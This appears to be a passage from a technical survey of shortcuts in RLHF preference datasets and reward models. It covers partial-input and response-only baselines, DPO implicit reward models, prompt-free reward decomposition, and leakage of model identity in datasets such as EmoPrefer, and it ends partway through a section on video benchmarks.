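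The Compar:IA data contain a clear example of a remnant. Some models reason in writing before they answer, and the released data sometimes include this hidden reasoning inside the answer, between special markers. The markers show that the response came from a reasoning model, and the extra text would inflate its length. Zilinskas and colleagues removed the marked passages before counting anything. Discarding every marked response instead would have lost 86 votes, less than 0.1% of their data, so these cases could hardly affect a baseline's overall accuracy.

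There is a weaker hint in Anthropic's harmlessness data. When Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs whose labels were misleading according to T5 and trained a model on the rest with DPO, the model became much less likely to invent further turns of the conversation. Speaker labels left inside some responses could cause a model to invent turns, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

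Neither case shows that a trace predicted the preference label, and the studies of formatting and length described so far would have missed most traces of this kind, so how common they are in public preference data remains unclear. An auditor can look for them by training a classifier on only the first and last few tokens of each response, then removing special tokens and surrounding spaces, making the quotation marks uniform, and training the classifier again. If its accuracy falls, those details helped predict the label.

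### Why DPO may be more sensitive to exact words

Small differences in wording may matter more for some training methods than for others. A model trained with DPO also works as a reward model, because the quantity DPO uses in place of a score can rank responses. Researchers call such a model an *implicit* reward model and call ordinary reward models *explicit*. The two kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, yet earlier studies found that the implicit kind usually ranks new responses less accurately. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this gap to the implicit kind's stronger reliance on token-level cues.

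Their explanation starts with what one training step does to the score of a new response $\bar y$. For an explicit model whose internal representations stay fixed, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_c} - h_{y_r} \rangle,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and a response. The score rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. Since representations partly capture meaning, a response can benefit without sharing a single word with the chosen one.

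For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the tokens match. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of its synonyms. Training on "Yes, I agree" can therefore lower the score of "Certainly", even though both express agreement.

The clearest case is when each response is a single token. With the representations fixed, each token $v$ has its own vector $u_v$, and the probability that it comes next depends on $\langle u_v, h_x\rangle$, where $h_x$ represents the prompt. The DPO loss compares two tokens after the same prompt, so the vectors of all other tokens cancel, and training changes only those of the chosen and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appeared as responses keep their original vectors, so their scores stay equal and the implicit model's accuracy on them is exactly 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model can still rank them correctly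 if its representations separate good answers from bad ones.

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. You would expect this if training on one phrase lowered the scores of its synonyms.

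With real preference data the picture was less extreme. The table gives average accuracies for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
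| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH results fit the theory well. The implicit models did as well as the explicit ones on new pairs from the same dataset, but fell almost to chance on mathematics pairs from another source. On UltraFeedback, the explicit models fell further after rewording, by 8.7 points against 4.4, although they stayed ahead. Razin and colleagues argue that new pairs from the same dataset already test for different wording, which would explain why the implicit models were so far behind before any rewording. But after training on UltraFeedback, the implicit models led by ten points on mathematics and code, so token-level cues can't account for every difference between the two kinds.

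They also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised 99.3% of new cases correctly but could not produce a single correct route.

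The study suggests that a wording cue found by a partial-input baseline may harm an implicit reward model more than an explicit one trained on the same pairs. It compares types of reward model, so it doesn't identify which tokens in UltraFeedback predict the label.

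## Can a model pick the preferred response without the prompt, or from part of the text?

A model can often pick the preferred response without the prompt or from part of the text, though the evidence is less direct than it is for length. One released reward model kept preferring the same responses by similar margins after researchers swapped in other prompts, and reward models trained on only the first half of each response score about as well as models trained on whole responses. Most of these experiments test trained models rather than the data, and few studies run the obvious baseline for the data, a classifier trained on the two responses alone.

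### Both responses without the prompt

A limited literature search found no study that trained a response-only classifier on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or a similar dataset and compared its accuracy with that of a model given the full input. The experiment would be easy to run, since anyone who can train a reward model can train a second one with the prompts left blank.

The closest comparison is Yang and colleagues' study of emotion descriptions, in which a video clip takes the place of the prompt. They fine-tuned one model on the two descriptions alone and a related model of similar size on the descriptions, video frames and sound. They scored both by weighted F1, which is similar to accuracy and is about 50 for random guessing. On 1,625 pairs, the text-only model scored 66.5 and the audio-visual model 66.8. On the 310 pairs with descriptions of similar length, the scores were 65.6 and 65.3.

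Including the clip therefore made no measurable difference, although annotators were asked to pick the description that fitted the clip better. The clip may have had little influence on the labels, or models of this size may be poor at recognizing emotions in video. The second explanation would be less plausible for text prompts, so a similar result on HH-RLHF would be stronger evidence that the labels barely depend on the prompt.

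Hiding a text prompt also removes only part of its information, because a response usually reveals much of the question. For example, a worked solution to a mathematics problem tends to repeat the problem's numbers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a reward model pick the best of several solutions, with and without the question. Accuracy over four benchmarks averaged 64.4% with no selection. Picking the best of 16 solutions raised it to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without, so about four fifths of the gain remained when the question was hidden. With four solutions to choose from, half of the gain remained.

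The same team found that giving the reward models a wrong question changed their scores more than removing the question did. Replacing the question with one from another problem had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers in the original question had the largest effect. The models evidently compared the solution with the question when they had one. They were trained on labels for whether a solution was correct, so they may differ from models trained on preference pairs. Since nobody retrained them without questions, the results are evidence about these models, not about their training data.

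### One response without its rival

A classifier that sees only one response has a harder task, because it must label the response as chosen or rejected without seeing the alternative. Kirin's single-response classifier got 54.9% of these labels right on HH-RLHF. When Kirin used the classifier's scores to rank the two responses in each pair, the ranking was correct for 60.8% of pairs. The classifier trained on differences between responses reached 61.5%, but the gap was within the margin of error.

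Accuracy is higher on pairs (60.8%) than on single responses (54.9%) partly because the classifier has two scores to compare. If the scores were normally distributed and the two in each pair were independent, 54.9% on single responses would correspond to about 57% on pairs. The rest of the gap suggests that something raises or lowers both scores in a pair together, most likely the conversation they share. This shared effect largely cancels out when the classifier ranks a pair, but it adds noise when a single cut-off has to separate chosen from rejected responses across all conversations.

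An auditor who trains a classifier on single responses should therefore also report how well it ranks pairs, or the result will understate how much the responses reveal. Kirin's inputs included the conversation before each response, so neither figure shows how well a classifier would do without the prompt.

### Why a reward model can fit the data without the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a Bradley-Terry reward model can lower its training loss while ignoring every prompt. There are far more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so the same two responses rarely appear with more than one prompt. If the wine-stain pair appears once, with response A chosen, any function that scores A above B fits the pair, whether or not the function depends on the prompt.

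A dataset can contradict a function that picks the preferred response without the prompt only if it contains the same two responses under another prompt with the opposite label. Ordinary preference data almost never include such cases. SHP reuses comments in many pairs, but always under the same Reddit post.

An ordinary held-out test can fail to show that a model ignores prompts. Such a model might do badly on new pairs if it had only memorised the old ones, but response features such as length and layout often predict the winner in new pairs from the same source too.

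Mao and colleagues tested a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on pairs from two of its training datasets. They measured how much higher the model scored the chosen response than the rejected one, then replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the dataset and measured the gap again. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so they were largely determined by the responses.

It is less clear whether that is a fault, because there may be no right choice after the prompt is swapped. If the new prompt asks about income tax, both answers about wine stains are useless, and the model is hardly wrong to still prefer the better-written one.

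### Splitting the reward into two parts

Mao and colleagues go on to estimate how much of a reward depends on the prompt. They write it as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

Here $r_1$ is the *prompt-related reward* and $r_2$ is the *prompt-free reward*, which is the same for a given response whatever the prompt. A preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. This full gap $\Delta r$ between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the sum of a prompt-related gap $\Delta r_1$ and a prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$.

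Infinitely many splits satisfy this equation. To choose one, they first work out which response the model tends to prefer when the prompt is unknown. Preferences based on $r_1$ must contain no information about that tendency, and preferences based on $r_2$ must contain nothing beyond it. A useless split could still pass, with $r_1$ always favouring the first response and $r_2$ always the second, so they also require the preferences from $r_1$ to be as varied as possible over the dataset. They prove that a solution meets all these requirements if

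$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12 .$$

In words, once you subtract the prompt-free gap, the model favors neither response on average over the prompts that could have produced them. The left-hand side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search can find the value of $\Delta r_2$ that satisfies the equation without training another model.

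Suppose a reward model scores wine-stain response A, the longer answer, above B by 1 point for the original question, 1 point for a request for a quick tip, and 4 points for a request for full instructions. The prompt-free gap is the number that, when subtracted from each of these gaps, makes the average sigmoid of the results 0.5, with the three prompts weighted equally. Subtracting 2 gives an average of 0.47, so 2 is too high. Subtracting 1 gives 0.65 and subtracting 1.5 gives 0.56, so both are too low. Further halving of the interval leads to about 1.84, which leaves prompt-related gaps of −0.84, −0.84 and 2.16. The model prefers the long answer even for a quick tip because its general preference for A outweighs the effect of the request.

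In practice, Mao and colleagues sample prompts from the dataset and weight each by the probability that it would have led to these two responses. An answer about wine stains is very unlikely to have come from a question about income tax, so that question would get almost no weight. If nearly all the weight falls on the original prompt, the equation makes the prompt-free gap nearly equal to the full gap, even for a model that takes careful account of the prompt. The estimate therefore depends on how widely the weights are spread, as well as on the reward model.

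They also acknowledge that a simple sum may not suit every reward model, so they use only the prompt-free gap to guide training and don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

### Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

If a pair has a large prompt-free gap in favour of the chosen response, the model already gets it right for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and further training on it may strengthen the model's reliance on those reasons. On pairs where the gap is small or favours the rejected response, the model can improve only by learning something from the prompt or by weakening its general preference. Mao and colleagues therefore train on these pairs first.

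At each step, the method calculates the prompt-free gaps for a batch of pairs, divides them into a low and a high group, and smooths the boundary over successive batches. The model trains on pairs below the boundary. Pairs above it return to the pool for a limited number of further chances, because they may become useful as the model changes.

They first tried this on two artificial versions of SHP. In one, the longer response won 80% of the pairs. Under standard training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in pairs where the longer response won and fell in the others, as you would expect if the model was learning to prefer length. The new method put more pairs won by the shorter response into each batch, so it worked partly by rebalancing the data.

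For the other version, they took half of SHP and added a copy of each pair with the label reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. The instruction was to give the shortest possible answer if the longer response had originally won, and the longest possible answer otherwise. The same two responses therefore appeared under two prompts with opposite labels, an arrangement that ordinary data lack.

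The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models. The last two rows use a sample of 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a public collection.

| Training data | Starting model | Standard training | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, longer response wins 80% | Llama 3.2, 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with reversed copies | Llama 3.2, 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
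| RLHFlow | Llama 3, 8B | 72% | 82% |
| RLHFlow | Mistral, 7B | 66% | 75% |

A model trained on the original SHP pairs without the reversed copies scored 52.0%, so the method recovered nearly all of what standard training lost when the copies were added. On RLHFlow, the method also beat RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial combinations of prompts and responses, by five points for both starting models.

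The improvement also appeared in policies trained using the reward models. Mao and colleagues trained reward models on SHP, used each to pick the best and worst of several responses, and trained a policy on each model's pairs with DPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares each policy's answers with a baseline's. The length-adjusted win rate was 30.5% with the standard reward model, 39.5% with RRM and 40.6% with the new method.

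These are large gains over standard training, but they don't establish that the new reward models rely more on prompts. Pairs with small prompt-free gaps are often the ones the model currently gets wrong, so the gains could come just from training more on difficult pairs.

### Own prompt against other prompts

A newer test seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to score responses from the human-rated datasets HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four others drawn at random. Depending on the model, between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

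To check whether some prompts raise the score of any response, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite, generic reply. The original prompt then scored higher than the wrong one only 19% to 21% of the time, so its advantage with the real responses came from the match between prompt and response. Scores also fell, usually by less, when the wrong prompt made a related request.

The penalty for a wrong prompt depended on the end-of-sequence marker, which readers never see. In four of the five models that use this marker, removing it reduced the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. The full penalty in those models was between about 3.2 and 3.7 standard deviations.

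QRM-Llama3-8B was not among the six models, but the two findings could both hold for a single reward model. Suppose it gives response A 5 points and response B 4 under their own prompt, and 2 points and 1 point under a random one. Both scores fall by 3 points, so the model responds to the mismatch, but A still leads by 1 point, so the gap that Mao and colleagues measure hasn't changed. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, any change that both responses share cancels out in a test based on gaps.

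The Bradley-Terry loss also cancels it, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training on pairs therefore allows a model to lower its scores for off-topic responses but doesn't require it to. Three of the six models were trained on pairs and three on ratings of single responses, and both groups passed the test easily.

So a reward model can be good at recognising whether a response belongs to its prompt and still make little use of the prompt when both responses belong to it. Both usually seem to belong in HH-RLHF, where Oprea and Bâra found that chosen and rejected responses are both highly similar in meaning to the prompt. A model that only checked relevance would have trouble telling them apart.

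### Only the opening of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt and cut off the end of both responses. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each response's tokens and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
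| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Accuracy with half of each response matched or nearly matched accuracy with the full text on three datasets and exceeded it on RLHFlow. But the effect of cutting responses varied by kind of test. With Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. The rise on RLHFlow also came from reasoning, where accuracy went from 59.8% to 83.7% at the 50% cut. The later parts of responses therefore mattered for some kinds of test, and it isn't obvious why removing them helped so much on reasoning.

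In another experiment, Qi and colleagues shortened the responses for evaluation too, which is closer to a partial-input baseline. They trained separate models on UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 88.3% with the first half, 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. With only the first tenth, the models therefore kept more than half of their advantage over guessing.

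Before DPO training on Skywork pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose to 24.9% after training on whole responses, 25.2% with the first half of each response, and 24.9% with the first 40%. With only the first quarter, it was 21.1%, so DPO no longer helped.

Openings may matter in text written by language models because the first few words often determine whether the rest is a refusal or an attempt to help, and each later word depends on what came before. Qi and colleagues found that DPO changed a policy's word choices mostly near the start of an answer. They also generated answers by taking the first tokens from the DPO-trained model and the rest from its starting model. This gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than mixing the two models throughout.

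Qi and colleagues included SHP, whose comments were written by people, to see whether the pattern depended on model-written text. Accuracy still fell by only three points when the reward model trained on the first quarter of each response. They conclude that information is probably concentrated near the start because of the structure of responses themselves.

Length could also explain their result, because cutting both responses by the same percentage preserves their relative lengths. Half of a 240-word answer is still longer than half of a 110-word one. In SHP, length alone supplies about half of the usable information that Zhang and colleagues could extract from the text, so a model could learn much of what predicts the label even if the openings aren't especially informative.

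To test the opening, an auditor should keep the same number of tokens from the start of both responses, perhaps 20, and set aside pairs in which either response is shorter. Blanking the prompt too would show whether the opening words predict the winner by themselves. The results also depend on the model. If a small reward model can't recognise a mistake in the final paragraph, deleting that paragraph won't lower its accuracy, even if the mistake decided the label.

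### Pairs that swap places when the context changes

Dataset builders can make a response-only baseline fail by design. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues did this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* with the RPR ("reasonable preference reversal") dataset. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a prompt, two responses, and two contexts that lead to opposite preferences. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other calls for the effect on the food industry. Each response suits one of the contexts.

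If both versions are in the test set, a classifier that ignores the context gets one right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. This is true of a response-only baseline and of a classifier that sees the prompt without the added context. Pitis and colleagues report the second of these. The table gives the range over nine models. In RPR Criteria the context is a short statement of what matters, and in RPR Scenarios it describes the user's situation. Preference Bench is an older dataset whose pairs also come with a context.

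| Test set | Without the context | With the context |
|---|---|---|
| RPR Criteria | 49–52% | 68–99% |
| RPR Scenarios | 49–52% | 63–96% |
| Preference Bench | 80–95% | 81–95% |

On Preference Bench, the models could usually identify the preferred response without being told what to look for, so a high score is weak evidence that a model uses the context. On RPR, a model has to use the context to score well above 50%. People who checked 100 examples of each RPR version agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time, so bad labels don't explain the low scores without context.

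Goyal and colleagues balanced their visual question answering data on the same principle, but RPR goes further by reversing every label.

Pitis and colleagues also told models to prefer bad responses. Unlike a swap to an unrelated prompt, this test has a clear right answer, because a model that followed the instruction would mostly pick the responses labelled as worse. A model that keeps picking the other responses is failing to use the text that should decide the preference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still picked the originally preferred response in 86.5% of Preference Bench pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 30.9%. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on RPR and UltraFeedback lowered its rate from 50.5% to 29.3%.

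RPR can still contain another kind of shortcut. In the pizza example, one context mentions the "economic impact" of pineapple, and the response that suits it says "from an economic perspective". A classifier could match the word "economic" without judging which essay is better. A response-only baseline can't detect this cue because it doesn't see the context, but a classifier given only the number of words each response shares with the context could detect it.

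## Is knowing which model wrote each response enough?

Knowing which model wrote each response is enough to predict the labels in many constructed datasets. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a classifier given only the model names can get every label right. In the human-labelled datasets described below, the model names alone predict the winner in about two thirds to four fifths of pairs, often as well as a trained judge that is given the responses.

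### How text gives its author away

Reward models and policies aren't told which model wrote a response, so the model's identity can become a shortcut only if the response reveals it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and fine-tuned a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right on 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

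Removing the obvious cues only slightly reduced how accurately a response could be matched to the model that wrote it. With four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph, and 91.4% when it prohibited formatting. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased or translated the responses, and it was about 50% from the first token alone. An audit that controls for length and Markdown therefore still leaves many cues to which model wrote a response.

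Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the classifier identified the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it distinguished the 7-billion-parameter model from the 72-billion-parameter one with 83.4% accuracy. If a dataset always took the chosen response from the larger of these two and the rejected response from the smaller, the same classifier would correctly label 83.4% of responses as chosen or rejected without seeing the other response in the pair. Some of the cues it uses may be signs of quality, but its training doesn't require them to be.

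### One fixed pair of models

Curci and colleagues work out how much a stylistic habit reveals when the same two models write every pair. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as headers. A classifier that sees only this feature picks the response that has it and guesses when both or neither do, so its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = P(\text{only chosen}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{both or neither}).$$

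Since the probabilities of "only chosen", "only rejected" and "both or neither" add up to 1, this equals

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P(\text{only chosen}) - P(\text{only rejected})\big].$$

Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have the feature, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. Each share is the probability that only that response has the feature plus the probability that both do. The "both" part cancels when you subtract one share from the other, which leaves

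$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

The absolute value covers the case where the rejected model shows the feature more often, and the classifier should pick the response without it.

Suppose the chosen model uses headers in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%. If they do so independently, only the chosen response has headers in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the remaining 38% are ties. A classifier that picks the response with headers and guesses on ties is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs.

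The result doesn't depend on Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two models write independently given the prompt. If the chosen model used headers every time the rejected one did, 50% of pairs would have headers only in the chosen response, none would have them only in the rejected response, and 50% would be ties, which also gives 75%. The formula also holds for any binary feature, including correctness, although they assume that the feature is *spurious*, meaning that the policy should be indifferent to it.

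This is the same formula as for a stray end marker. With a fixed pair of models, though, $p_c$ and $p_r$ reflect the models' consistent habits, so collecting more pairs won't bring them closer together. A classifier can also combine many such habits and do better than it could with any one of them.

An overall score can miss the problem if the models' habits depend on the subject. Suppose one model uses headers in 80% of its responses to coding prompts and the other in 30%, and these rates are reversed for an equal number of mathematics prompts. Each model then uses headers 55% of the time overall, so the header classifier scores 50%, although it would score 75% within each subject. A language model can easily tell code from mathematics and learn to favour headers in one and avoid them in the other. The two subjects therefore need separate baselines, as helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons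 do.

*TOUMAII* (2026) uses a similar design for 4.5 million pairs that teach models to call software tools. The chosen response is always the reference answer from an existing dataset, and the rejected one always comes from a model. The builders checked that chosen responses get the highest reward, but that reward measures agreement with the reference, so the check couldn't have failed.

### A pool of models

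If a builder draws the two authors from a larger pool, the difference in habits changes from pair to pair. Curci and colleagues show that the accuracy then depends on the average difference:

$$\overline{\mathrm{Acc}} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|\,\text{average of } (p_c - p_r)\,\big|$$

Suppose the model that wrote the chosen response uses more headers than the other model in half of the pairs, and fewer by the same amount in the other half. The average difference in header use is then zero, and headers don't help predict which response was chosen.

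This outcome requires two conditions. Whatever selects the chosen response must judge only by qualities that ought to matter, which is hard for AI judges and human raters. The feature must also be unrelated to those qualities across the pool. If better models tend to use more headers, headers will still predict the label. If 60% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones have headers, the classifier scores 57.5%. Curci and colleagues attribute this remaining predictive power to the models available rather than to how the builder paired them, and they don't expect a larger pool to remove it.

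Model identity is the clearest example of a shortcut that pooling doesn't remove. Pooling can cancel out a habit that strong and weak models share, but a strong model still wins more than half of its comparisons.

### What models learned from fixed pairs

To test the theory, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset made for the small model Olmo 2 1B. The dataset's original responses came from many models, and an AI judge had ranked them. The researchers replaced these with responses from five fixed pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen.

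The length heuristic became much more accurate for some model pairs. The chosen response was longer 55.3% of the time in the original data, compared with 81.7% for the Qwen3 pair (4 and 0.6 billion parameters) and 87.0% for the Gemma 2 pair (27 and 9 billion). For the two Olmo 2 pairs, it was longer only 47.7% and 43.8% of the time.

Formatting could still distinguish the models when length couldn't. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a logistic regression used eleven features such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer. Its AUC was 0.83 for an Olmo 2 pair whose responses were similar in length, and a perfect 1.00 for another pair, chosen to show an extreme case.

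Some of these markers could be part of the expected answer format. Curci and colleagues reply that the markers would then appear in both responses and couldn't distinguish them, but this is true only if both models follow the format. If a small model omits a required marker, it has made a real mistake that a policy should learn to avoid.

They then trained several models with DPO. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

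| Model trained | Many models, AI judge | One fixed pair (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5, 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral, 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Fixed pairs helped much less than the original data. Olmo 2 1B, the model the prompts were meant for, gained 4.80 points over four benchmarks from the original data and lost 0.14 on average with fixed pairs. Yet during training, the models became about 27 percentage points better at ranking the chosen response above the rejected one on fixed pairs than on the original data. This is consistent with learning to recognise which model wrote each response. Fixed pairs could also be easier to rank because responses from a large and a very small model differ more in quality.

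The original data include responses from more models than the fixed pairs do, and they also use a judge, so the last column better shows the effect of which models wrote the responses. For the dataset in that column, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. Three of the four trained models did better with this dataset than with the fixed pairs, but still clearly worse than with the judged data.

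A classifier that knew which model wrote each response would still get every label right in the nine-model dataset, because the higher-tier model's response is always labeled as preferred. Mixing models can weaken the link between any one habit and the label, but not the link between authorship and the label. The improvement is therefore consistent with the researchers' theory about stylistic habits, but the nine models also differ from the earlier ones in quality. No experiment changed the style features directly, so it is unclear how much of the poor result they caused.

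Other teams have had success with similar data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested this on reasoning, using a 7-billion-parameter model's responses as chosen and a 3-billion-parameter model's as rejected. DPO on these pairs improved the trained models about as much as DPO on pairs in which a correct answer from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, was chosen over an incorrect one. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a case in which training a model to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but DPO on the same reasoning paired with deliberately worse responses made it better.

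So fixed pairs can teach something useful, but DPO will also learn a difference unrelated to quality. In a controlled test from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the responses in each pair differed in their number of bold sections, and the trained model began writing more sections. Whether a fixed pair helps probably depends on how much of the difference between its two authors is worth learning.

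### The EmoPrefer audit

The role of model identity is less certain when humans label the pairs, because annotators don't know which model wrote each response. Yang and colleagues examined this in EmoPrefer, the dataset of emotion descriptions for video clips. Its second version has 2,096 pairs, each labelled by one annotator. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always come from different models. Without the 471 pairs that annotators marked "same", 1,625 remain.

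The main baseline was a logistic regression with 18 inputs. Four describe the lengths of the two descriptions, and the other 14 are binary indicators of who wrote them. The authors' names come from the dataset's metadata, which the trained judges aren't given. The baseline therefore measures how much knowing the authors helps, and it wouldn't be a valid entry in the benchmark's competition.

The table compares it with judges built on 7-billion-parameter models. Scores are again weighted F1, and guessing scores about 50. The middle column covers pairs whose lengths differ by less than 15%. The last column covers the conflicting slice for identity, meaning pairs where the annotator preferred the description from the model that wins less often.

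| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar lengths (310) | Conflicting slice (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Identity only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and identity | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge, 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Judge, 16 frames and sound | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |
| Judge, 8 frames, no sound | 67.0 | 65.0 | 27.4 |
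| Judge that explains its choice first | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Judge without training on EmoPrefer | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

Length and identity together scored 65.8, with a 95% interval of 63.2 to 68.2. The four main fine-tuned judges scored 66.5 to 67.2, all within that interval. The judges also had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues kept the version of each that scored best on the held-out pairs.

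The combined classifier relied mostly on author identity. On pairs of similar length, it lost only 1.4 points, while the length-only classifier fell to 40.0. The seven authors' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the wordiest author won only 63% of the time, so identity wasn't just another measure of length. Always picking the response whose author had the higher win rate in the training data matched 66% of the labels.

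The trained judges could have inferred each description's author from its text alone. A simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words identified the author with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

Two controls confirm that the baseline relied on model identity. Shuffling the model names relative to the labels and retraining lowered the identity-only score from 65.5 to 47.3. Swapping the two names at test time reversed 45% of the combined classifier's choices, while swapping the lengths reversed 32%. Yang and colleagues note that these controls show what the classifier uses, not how the annotators decided.

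The conflicting slice is the best evidence about the trained judges. The four main judges picked the usual winner's description in 69% to 80% of these pairs, so they scored only 20.4 to 31.2, far below chance. Their choices clearly depend on which model wrote each response or on something closely tied to authorship.

They may still take quality into account. Suppose the usual winner wrote the better description in 80% of pairs, and annotators picked the better description 80% of the time. The annotators would then disagree with the usual winner in 32% of pairs, close to the 34% in EmoPrefer. In half of these disagreements, the usual winner would really have written the worse description, and in the other half the annotators would be mistaken. A perfect judge would therefore get only 50% of the slice right, so a low score on it is weaker evidence against a judge than it looks. But the main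 judges scored well below 50%, which annotator mistakes at this rate can't explain.

The judge without training on EmoPrefer is also hard to interpret. It picked the usual winner in 64% of the conflicting pairs without having seen the labels. Yang and colleagues infer that it shares the annotators' preferences in style. It might instead recognise, as the annotators do, that some authors write better descriptions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found a bias in reward models, which rank responses from their own base model, or from its family, slightly higher than other reward models do.

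Yang and colleagues looked for any remaining signal in the content by adapting ODIN, a training method that separates a content score from scores for suspected shortcuts. The content score alone reached 50.5 for a text judge and 46.2 for an audio-visual one, compared with 61.3 and 58.2 for similar judges trained without the separation. The audio-visual content score reached 58.4 on the conflicting slice, but only because it tended to give the usual winners lower scores.

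The near-chance results suggest that little signal remains once length and identity are removed. But Yang and colleagues warn that the separation may also remove real signs of quality that vary with style. If a model wins because its descriptions are more accurate, penalizing anything correlated with its win rate also penalizes accuracy.

EmoPrefer's first version couldn't separate the effect of which model wrote a description from the effect of the description's length. Three annotators agreed on every label, which should have reduced mistakes, but only two models wrote the descriptions, and only one pair had descriptions of similar length. Length alone and model identity alone each scored 79.7 on the 563 usable pairs.

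### Video benchmarks and Chatbot Arena

Identity is an even better predictor in some benchmarks for video reward models, where people compare clips from different video generators. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that never sees the videos and picks whichever generator beat the other more often in the rest of the data. The table compares the rule's accuracy with that of VideoReward, a leading reward model, and that of the best of nine reward models on each benchmark.

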